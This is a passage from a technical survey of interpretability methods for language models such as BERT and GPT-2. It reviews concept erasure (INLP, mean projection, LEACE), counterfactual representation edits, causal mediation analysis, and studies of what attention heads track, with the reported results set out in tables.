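The widest gap is between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the first classifier has the weight vector (1, 0), and the projection sets the first number to zero. A second classifier can still label three of the four nouns correctly from the second number. Removing its direction too sets both numbers to zero for every noun. BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers, so more directions can be removed before nothing is left, but each round can remove up to 41 of them if the classifier has 41 labels.

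### Removing six properties from BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the output of BERT-base's last layer, then had the model predict words from the altered vectors. The six properties were dependency labels, fine and coarse parts of speech, named entities, and whether a word begins or ends a phrase. They ran the experiment once with the word visible in the input, where BERT mostly has to reproduce it, and once with the word masked, as in BERT's training. They measured how often BERT predicted the right word and how far its probabilities for the whole vocabulary shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

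Accuracy may fall because of how much the representation was changed, regardless of what information was removed. One control therefore removes the same number of random directions. If accuracy falls as much as it did when the property was removed, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the property.

The other control gives the true label of each word back to the model. Elazar and colleagues appended 32 trainable numbers representing the label to each altered vector and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the earlier drop. They called this "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of that name, so "gold-label control" is clearer. They considered Hewitt and Liang's control task unsuitable here because its labels depend on word identity, and removing word identity would harm word prediction whether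 or not the model uses grammar.

These are the results for masked words:

| Property removed | Accuracy before (%) | After removing random directions | After removing the property | With gold labels | Divergence, random | Divergence, property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 | 7.77 | 7.77 |
| Fine part of speech | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 59.5 | 6.10 | 7.26 |
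| Coarse part of speech | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 | 66.5 | 0.45 | 3.36 |
| Named entity | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 60.4 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Start of phrase | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| End of phrase | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The evidence is clearest for coarse part of speech, where removing the property lowers the model's score by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for removing 240 random directions. The dependency result is uninformative because INLP removed 820 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, so both INLP and the random control left nothing in the vectors.

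Probes easily decode phrase boundaries, with accuracies of 85.5% and 83.2%, compared with about 59% for guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information hardly affects BERT's predictions, and prediction accuracy rises slightly when the words are visible. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

The gold-label control is lenient because the added label can make up for other damage caused by the removal. For five of the six properties, accuracy ends up higher than it was before the removal. The true part of speech of a hidden word is strong evidence about what the word is, and BERT normally has to infer it. The retraining may also raise accuracy.

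BERT's errors are more specific evidence, because they are the kind we would expect from a model that had lost information about word class. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy on masked conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or a verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the removal.

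### Does probe accuracy predict the harm?

Elazar and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that a probe's accuracy on a property doesn't correlate with the property's importance for word prediction. They based it on the experiment with visible words:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Points of word accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 87.1 |
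| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 81.8 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 32.2 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 10.9 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | −0.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | −0.3 |

They report a rank correlation of 0.085, with a *p*-value of 0.871. But with only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could have missed a strong relationship.

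Raw accuracy is also a poor way to compare these properties. The probe for named entities scores highest, but it beats always guessing the most common label by only seven points. If we rank the properties by this lead, the correlation with the points lost is 0.77. Properties with more directions removed also lost more points, without exception. Elazar and colleagues warned that such unequal removals make it hard to compare the importance of properties.

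The data do support the narrower conclusion that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can predict accurately. The result for phrase boundaries is enough to show this for the last step of word prediction, at least for linearly encoded information.

### Removing a property from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from intermediate layers and let the rest of BERT run as usual. When they removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than without the removal. The later layers had evidently reconstructed much of the information from what was left. When they removed it from higher layers, scores fell by 17 to 46 points.

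The layers where removing a property did the most harm were often not the layers where probes decoded it best. When the words were visible, removing coarse part of speech from layer 11 lowered word-prediction accuracy by 41 points, although probes could decode it with over 80% accuracy from every layer. This conflicts with Tenney and colleagues' pipeline claim, which placed part of speech in the early layers. When the words were masked, removal did the most harm at layer 3, its neighbours and layer 12. Probing studies usually leave the words visible, so their results may not describe how BERT predicts masked words.

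### What the removal leaves behind

INLP guarantees only that linear classifiers cannot recover the removed property. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. BERT's layers are also nonlinear, so if its predictions change little after the removal, it may still be using what remains of the property.

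The removal also depends on which vectors the researchers label. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs. An eraser trained on nouns alone could therefore leave the encoding of number in verbs in place.

In both cases, the experiment would underestimate how much the model uses the property. Removing too much has the opposite effect.

### What else the removal takes away

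Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied what happens when the property to be removed correlates with something else the model needs. They proved that a probe may use the correlated features even when the property's own features allow perfect accuracy. A classifier that maximizes the gap between classes will use correlated features if they widen the gap.

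In their example, a vector has one number for a person's profession and one for gender. A classifier decides between two professions by the sign of the first number, so it doesn't use gender. If the two correlate in the data, the probe for gender learns a slanted direction. With invented numbers, let that direction be (0.6, 0.8) and take two people in the same profession:

| | Before | After projection |
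|---|---|---|
| Person A | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Person B | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |

The first number now has opposite signs for the two people, so the classifier assigns them to different professions because of their gender. Trying to remove gender has made a fair classifier unfair. Its accuracy would also fall, and someone using amnesic probing would wrongly take that as evidence that the classifier had already been using gender.

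To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted property never varied, so that they could not learn to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words like "nobody" and "never". INLP should not have affected these classifiers, but it reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing whenever the data used for removal contained any correlation between negation and contradiction. Accuracy fell below 60% in two tasks with tweets.

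The random control wouldn't detect this problem, because removing a few random directions is unlikely to affect the features that matter. The gold-label control might, because the label can replace the lost information only to the extent that the two correlate. The theorem covers a simplified setting, in which separate numbers encode the property and the other information, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that current models may not meet its assumptions. The risk is still relevant to BERT because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a word's syntactic function correlates with its position in the sentence. Kumar and colleagues' experiments don't establish how much damage this does in BERT, because they chose tasks with two answers and controlled the strength of the correlation.

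Another objection is that the altered vectors may be unlike any that the model normally processes, so its errors may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) proposes that natural representations lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that removing a property should keep them there. Its method projects each change onto an estimate of that surface, and it preserved other information better than unrestricted changes did.

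Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tried to measure both kinds of failure in BERT. They altered the subject's grammatical number in sentences like "the boy with the keys [...] the door". They then used separate probes to check whether the subject's original number was gone (completeness) and whether the number of "keys" was unchanged (selectivity, in Elazar and colleagues' sense). Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention with 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other scores 0.45. No method was reliable in every layer, and removing number was far less reliable than swapping singular for plural. The standard for removal is strict, since it counts as complete only if a probe trained on ordinary vectors gives singular and plural equal probability.

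### Removing less: mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes so many directions partly because a support vector machine depends mainly on the vectors near the boundary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which uses all the vectors. It averages the vectors in each class and removes the direction that connects the two averages. On word embeddings, one such projection made gender linearly undetectable, while INLP needed 10 to 15. Adding random projections to mean projection reproduced INLP's other effects on the embeddings, which suggests that INLP's later rounds remove largely arbitrary directions. However, mean projection is sensitive to extreme vectors, a few of which can pull the average away from the rest of the class.

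*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes work that treats removal as a game in which one side chooses a projection and the other trains the best linear classifier it can on the result. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved the problem directly, without such a search. They proved that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. When the averages are equal, the predictor therefore does no better than it would if it received that same vector every time.

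Many transformations make the averages coincide, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. With μ for the average of all the vectors, it computes

$$r(x) = x - M^{+} Q M (x - \mu).$$

The matrix *M* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, *Q* picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. Applied to the four nouns, the two methods give:

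| Noun | Original vector | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural A | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
| Plural B | (1, 4) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| Singular A | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| Singular B | (−1, −4) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |

With either method, the plurals end up at the same two points as the singulars, but the nouns in each class stay distinct. The average squared change is 9 for the two rounds of INLP, 8.2 for mean projection and 5 for LEACE.

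Real data rarely match so neatly. Suppose that after erasure the plurals lie at −2 and 2 and the singulars at −1 and 1. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, but a non-linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by squaring the numbers. Even a threshold at 1.5 gets three of the four right, which the theorem allows because it covers only convex losses and accuracy isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about ranking-based scores.

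Non-linear removal is much harder. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, a 2024 survey of these methods, notes that more powerful interventions may cause more collateral damage. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies LEACE, then learns a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions similar. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general solution is feasible, because a representation could in principle contain a property in encrypted form. *MUtE* (2026) still describes the general problem as open.

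### Repeating the experiment with better tools

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with visible words. LEACE had to remove only 17 dimensions per layer, whereas INLP removed 360 and still left the property partly decodable. Removing the property with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues, using INLP, had also found layer 11 most important in this setting, but in the new run INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6, so results with INLP don't seem very stable.

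LEACE does little enough damage that Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer of a model in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. When they removed part of speech from Meta's LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Random removal had no effect. An older method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24 and would have made part of speech look much more important. Even LEACE may do too much damage in some models. It raised the loss of Pythia 6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model using only word frequencies would score.

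Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original experiment on BERT's last layer for three of the six properties. Here are their word accuracies for masked words, which were 57.0% before any removal:

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 17.0 | 13.9 | 33.3 |
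| As many random directions | 9.2 | 4.7 | 54.3 |
| Mean projection | 44.6 | 34.2 | 48.6 |
| As many random directions | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| LEACE | 48.2 | 37.6 | 50.4 |
| As many random directions | 56.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones for two of the properties, so the experiment could not show that BERT uses either property. One was fine-grained part of speech, for which Elazar and colleagues had found a clear effect. INLP had to remove 900 directions for this property in the new run, compared with 675 in theirs.

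This failure is partly a flaw in the control. INLP's directions overlap, so removing 738 of them for dependency labels eliminated only 425 of the vectors' 760 independent dimensions. Random directions hardly overlap, so removing 738 of them eliminates nearly everything. INLP therefore removed too much for the control to be informative, and the comparison doesn't show that BERT makes no use of dependency labels.

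Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, and removing the same number of random directions lowered BERT's score by less than half a point. The altered vectors also stayed closer to the originals. For dependency labels, their average cosine similarity to the originals (1 means the vectors point the same way) was 0.50 after INLP and 0.89 after LEACE. This weakens the objection that BERT fails only because the altered vectors are strange, but doesn't rule it out.

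Better evidence now supports the earlier conclusion that BERT uses linearly encoded parts of speech to predict words. It also supports the same conclusion for dependency labels, on which the original masked experiment was uninformative. Correlated properties may still account for some of the loss, because these methods remove whatever distinguishes the classes on average.

The size of the effects depends on the removal method. Removing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 23.7 points with INLP but only 6.5 with LEACE. The ranking of the properties also changed. In the original masked experiment, removing dependency labels did slightly more harm than removing fine part of speech, but with LEACE it did less than half as much.

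The claim that probe accuracy is unrelated to use remains untested with the newer methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the original data for named entities and phrase boundaries, which left three properties, too few to test for a correlation. They expected the newer methods to find no effect for phrase boundaries either. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a decodable property that BERT's last step hardly uses, but the evidence for this still comes from the 2020 experiment.

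## Changing representations: counterfactuals and causal mediation

If a model uses a property, erasing that property should make the model worse, but so would any other damage. Changing the property's value allows a sharper test. Suppose we change the subject from singular to plural in a model's vectors while it processes "the key to the cabinet". If the model uses the subject's number, it should start to prefer "are" to "is". General damage is unlikely to shift the model's verb preference in whichever direction we choose. Researchers call the altered vectors counterfactual representations, because they approximate what the model would have computed if the property had been different.

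### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

Giulianelli and colleagues first looked for where their LSTM's agreement errors begin. In sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the wrong verb form, probes decoded number less accurately at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. They therefore stopped the network right after the subject and had probes predict the verb's number from its hidden states and memory cells. They used the gradient of the probe's error to move these vectors a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then let the network continue.

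In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM originally scored "suggest" at −5.70 and "suggests" at −5.75, where closer to zero is better. After the edit, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, while the scores of the other words hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the 41 original English sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, a gain of three sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the 369 nonsense versions, a gain of 18.

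Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found features the LSTM uses. The edit requires the right answer in advance, so it can't correct errors in new text. They also edited only towards the correct grammatical number and did not compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

### One sentence, two parses

In *What if This Modified That?* (2021), Tucker, Qian and Levy applied the idea to parse trees in BERT-large. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the gap takes "was" if a new clause starts at "the dog", and "were" if the boy and the dog are both falling. The researchers trained versions of Hewitt and Manning's structural probes, adjusted the vectors at one layer so that the probe's output matched one of the two trees as closely as possible, and ran the remaining layers as usual.

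At layers 4 to 21, edits with a three-layer distance probe raised the probability of plural verbs more when they used the tree for "were" than when they used the tree for "was". Edits with depth probes had no consistent effect, although these probes also predicted syntax well. No probe had a consistent effect in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions.

A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) argued in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that such negative results can be false. Suppose a vector contains the same information twice, as (1, 1), and the probe uses the second number while the model's later layers use the first. Editing the vector to (1, −1) flips the probe's prediction but leaves the model's output unchanged. Tucker and colleagues found signs of this duplication at BERT-base's fourth layer. They estimated that the first half of each vector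 held 2.2 units of information about a word's depth in the tree and the second half held 2.6, but the whole vector held only 2.7.

They therefore trained probes with dropout, so that a probe can't rely on a single copy. Edits made with these probes changed ordinary BERT's predictions, even when the edits targeted depth. They also changed a question-answering model's answers to questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Supplying the correct parse improved its answers on a difficult test set. Insufficient training explains part of the earlier failure, since ordinary distance probes also had a small effect when trained for longer.

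Two models that classify whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect. Tucker and colleagues inferred that these models may not use syntax. But one model already scored 99% on one of the two tests, so a correct parse could hardly have raised that score.

### Inside or outside the relative clause

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the verb belongs outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT's representation of the gap indicated that it was inside the clause, the verb should agree with "officers". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this with a method called AlterRep. They used INLP to find directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. But instead of deleting what lies along those directions, they set its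 sign and multiplied its size by four. Here is an invented vector whose first number is positive inside a clause and negative outside:

| Operation | Vector at the gap |
|---|---|
| None | (−0.5, 2) |
| Erase the property | (0, 2) |
| Encode "inside" | (2, 2) |
| Encode "outside" | (−2, 2) |

The real edit used eight directions. The sentences used to find them contained only past-tense verbs, which have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to encode the verb's number.

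Encoding "inside" at layer 7 of BERT-base raised the probability of the wrong verb form by 14 percentage points in sentences with an attractor. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but the average had been only 8%. On sentences that BERT originally got wrong, encoding "outside" lowered it by up to 16 points. The edits had no significant effect where the grammar predicts none, such as when both nouns have the same number. Edits along random directions did not produce the expected pattern.

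Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds, though less strongly, so BERT's encoding of relative clauses is partly general. But BERT also relies on other information, since the correct verb kept more than three quarters of the probability even after the strongest edit. The edit changed only the vector at the gap, and the rest of the sentence still contained information about where the clause ended.

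In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues (2021) instead gave the language model an additional adversarial training task, from which it learns representations that are counterfactual with respect to a chosen concept. Their method therefore compares two trained models rather than two states of the same model.

### Why edits and erasure gave different answers

Giulianelli and colleagues found that an LSTM uses what their probes detect, while Elazar and colleagues found that BERT can predict words without the phrase boundaries that probes detect easily. The two results are compatible, because a verb's form depends on the subject's number, but predicting a word does not obviously require knowing where phrases end. The two groups also edited the representations at different points. Giulianelli and colleagues changed the LSTM's state right after the subject, several words before the network had to choose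 a verb form. Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from the output of BERT's last layer, by which point earlier layers might already have used them.

In the relative-clause experiment, probes decoded clause boundaries accurately at every layer of BERT-base, but changing that information affected the verb as expected only in the middle layers. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model uses what a probe finds separately for each property, layer and task. Belinkov cites conflicting results on whether probing scores are even a rough guide to what a model uses. Lovering and colleagues found that models' predictions tended to be consistent with a property when it was easy to extract, as measured by description length. Tamkin and colleagues found a mismatch between the features that probes decode well and those that matter in fine-tuning.

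### Direct and indirect effects

All these edits need a probe to locate the property. Causal mediation analysis instead changes a word in the input and measures which parts of the network pass the change on to the output. The method comes from statistics. A drug may affect patients' health directly, but it may also give them headaches for which they take aspirin. The aspirin also affects their health, so it is a mediator of the drug's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons (single numbers in the network's vectors) and attention heads as mediators of gender bias.

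They gave a model the beginning "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". In their example, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the ratio to 13.1. An effect is the new ratio divided by the original one, minus 1. To find the role of one neuron, they ran the model on one sentence while giving the neuron the value it has in the other. The last two ratios here are invented:

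| Input | Neuron | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | unchanged | 0.14 | |
| man | unchanged | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| man | value from "nurse" | 11.2 | direct: 79 |
| nurse | value from "man" | 0.28 | indirect: 1 |

The direct effect is how much the output changes when the input changes but the neuron keeps its original value. The indirect effect is how much the output changes when the input stays the same but the neuron is given the value it had in the run with the changed input. Inserting a value from another run in this way later became known as activation patching. The two effects need not add up to the total effect in a non-linear network, though they nearly did for attention heads.

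Vig and colleagues found that bias depended on a small part of GPT-2 small. Changing 4% of the neurons at the profession word was enough to match the total effect, and 57% of those neurons were in the embeddings and the first layer. To study attention, they changed "she" to "he" in sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Changing the attention weights of 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing those of all 144. The first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5.

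Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a few heads chosen for their large contributions could match the sum of all the heads' contributions. For BERT, Vig and colleagues got mixed results that depended on how they scored continuations of several words, which a masked model can't score in the usual way.

Vig and colleagues also reported that neurons reinforce each other, because the individual effects in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all neurons together. Part of this gap may come from using ratios. If ten neurons each double the ratio independently, each has an effect of 1 and the sum is 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. They report that their results hold with other measures, but the gap alone doesn't show that the neurons interact.

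### Which neurons carry agreement?

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the method to number agreement in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, and measured how much this changed the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. In GPT-2, the total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. An effect of 1,000 would result, for example, if the correct form were about 32 times as probable as the wrong one with either subject. Phrases containing another noun reduced the effect, while adverbs between subject and verb increased it. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects.

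They located the effect by averaging the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects grew towards the top layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the bottom layers and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet, which learns to predict words in many orders, showed only the second. In larger models, the effects were spread over more layers, with lower peaks.

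Finlayson and colleagues interpreted the two patterns as two mechanisms for agreement, but part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Vig and colleagues changed neurons only at the profession word. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same at the subject, GPT-2's architecture would produce much of the pattern. GPT-2 predicts each word from the vector of the word before it. In "the athlete", that word is the subject, so its neurons affect the prediction of the verb right up to the top layer. In "the mother behind the cars", information about "mother" must reach "cars" through attention before the top layer, and changing the neurons at "mother" after that can have no effect. XLNet predicts a word from a separate vector at that word's own position, which would explain why it showed only one pattern.

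Finlayson and colleagues also found that similar constructions shared more of their most important neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlaps at layer 21 of 24 resembled what they expected from the constructions' grammar, but they chose this layer because it matched best. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that large language models use shared units across types of agreement. Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern for attention heads, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* still describes the sharing of heads between constructions as largely unexplored.

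### Testing the methods themselves

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, observe that most interpretability studies devise their own evaluations and often don't define which causal units they mean, which makes it hard to tell whether one method works better than another. To compare methods, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built CausalGym, which adapts the SyntaxGym test sentences to measure how well edits found by different methods change a model's output. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by optimizing the effect of swapping values along it, did better than linear probes and the other methods. This is partly because CausalGym measures the kind of effect that distributed alignment search optimizes, while a probe is trained only to predict labels.

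In Canby and colleagues' tests on BERT, swapping singular for plural was far more reliable than removing grammatical number, which is another reason to change a property rather than erase it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced how a model produces the information that a probe detects. They replaced the feed-forward networks of Gemma 2 2B with approximations made of sparse features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then calculated which features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next token, and removed each group in turn. The original scores were 102.5 for a toxicity probe and 41.9 for a truthfulness probe:

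| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Contribute only to the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Contribute to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues concluded that the model uses separable mechanisms to detect a concept and to choose its output. For toxicity, much of what the probe detects did not affect the next token. But removing the shared features lowered both scores even more, so the separation is only partial, especially for truthfulness. The experiment also covers just one token, and a model that detects toxic language might use that information later in its answer.

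## What attention heads look at, and which heads matter

Researchers can read attention weights without training a probe or changing the model. They run a sentence through BERT-base, save one table of weights for each of the model's 144 heads, and look for heads whose largest weights connect words that are also connected in a dependency tree. A match shows which words a head gives the most weight to, but the model might work just as well without that head. Several teams therefore also removed heads and measured how the model's performance changed.

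### From weights to dependency relations

Vig had built a viewer for BERT's attention and described the patterns he saw. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured such patterns by treating each head as a classifier that needs no training. For any word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the largest attention weight.

"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) compares attention with treebanks, which annotate whole words, but BERT splits about 8% of the words in the paper's data into pieces. The paper therefore adds up the attention weights to a word's pieces and averages the weights from them. Suppose BERT splits "keys" into "key" and "s". If the weights from "the" are 0.3 to "key" and 0.1 to "s", the weight from "the" to "keys" is 0.4. If the weights to "cabinet" are 0.6 from "key" and 0.2 from "s", the weight from "keys" to "cabinet"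 is 0.4. The weights from each word still add up to 1.

The researchers compared these predictions with the dependency relations in the Penn Treebank. Their baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using the best distance for each relation. Here are some of the results for the best head:

| Relation | Example | Layer and head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
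|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | **the** – **ball** | 8, 11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | **ball** – **chased** | 8, 10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | **was** – **eaten** | 4, 10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | **on** – **table** | 9, 6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | **dog** – **barks** | 8, 2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | **stock** – **market** | 4, 10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
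| All relations together | | 7, 6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

An attention head's 70.4% accuracy on noun modifiers only matches the baseline of always choosing the next word. The result for direct objects is much stronger, because objects occur at varying distances from their verbs and a fixed-distance baseline often misses them. No single head does well on syntax as a whole.

Head 4 in layer 5 also did fairly well at coreference. It linked an expression to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

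Since different heads match different relations, Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on all 144 heads together. With $\alpha^k_{ij}$ for the weight that head *k* gives from word *i* to word *j*, the probability that *j* depends on *i* is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\right).$$

This probe has 288 parameters and finds the right parent for 61% of words. A version that also receives word embeddings, which let it use different heads for different words, reaches 77%. That version scores 30% on a BERT with random weights apart from its embeddings, and a small network that receives only word embeddings and distances scores 58%. Attention therefore adds a good deal of information beyond the words alone. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which uses BERT's vectors, had scored about 80%, so Clark and colleagues inferred that the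 vectors contain little syntactic information that is missing from the attention weights. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since the structural probe uses a single layer and its links have no direction.

### Attention to the separator

Most of BERT's attention is unrelated to dependency relations. On 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, four heads gave more than half their weight to the previous token and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their weight so widely that no word received more than about 10%.

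In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the separator, a symbol that its input format places after each passage. The separator occurs twice in an input of up to 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention.

Clark and colleagues proposed that a BERT head attends to the separator when the head's function does not apply, as a kind of "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's error at predicting masked words. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing it has very little effect. They had considered another explanation, that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read. In that case the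 separator's own attention should be spread across the passage, but more than 90% of it went to the two separators.

### Five patterns, and no whole trees

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention maps by their shape. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks, labelled about 400 maps by hand, and trained an image classifier to label the rest:

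| Pattern | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|
| Vertical | Mostly the separator and the symbol that begins every input |
| Diagonal | The previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of these two |
| Block | Tokens within the same sentence, when the input has two |
| Heterogeneous | Varies with the input |

They thought the heterogeneous maps were the most likely to reflect linguistic structure. These made up 32% to 61% of the maps, depending on the task. That is an upper limit on the share that reflects linguistic structure, because a map can vary with the input without following any linguistic relation. The percentages are also approximate, because the classifier had an F1 score of 0.86.

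The diagonal pattern makes it harder to identify heads that track grammar. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates had diagonal maps. Related words in English are often neighbours, so a head that always attends to the next word will appear to track syntax. The researchers suggested repeating the analysis in languages with freer word order.

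Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the search with BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and added an untrained network as a control. The best head found 86.4% of direct objects, compared with 40.5% for always guessing the word at a fixed distance and 12.9% for the best head of the untrained network. For subjects the figures were 60.7%, 40.4% and 16.8%. The untrained network's low scores show that choosing the best of so many heads does not by itself produce high accuracy.

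They then tried to extract whole trees. For each head, they treated the attention weights as strengths of possible links between words and computed the tree with the greatest total strength. The best trees usually beat a baseline that links each word to its neighbour, but only slightly, even though they gave their method, and not the baseline, the true root of each sentence. They concluded that BERT has heads that specialize in particular relations but none that parses whole sentences.

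BERT may still represent syntax trees. Hewitt and Manning recovered most of the trees' edges from its vectors, and Clark and colleagues did much better with combined heads than with single ones. Htut and colleagues also left the special symbols out of the attention maps, as many studies do. Rogers and colleagues object that if attention to those symbols affects BERT's predictions, conclusions based only on attention between words are not justified.

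### Removing heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. They identified three functions. Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads beat a fixed-distance baseline by at least 10% on at least one dependency relation. One head in the first layer favours rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head attended most to the rarest word in the sentence 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words.

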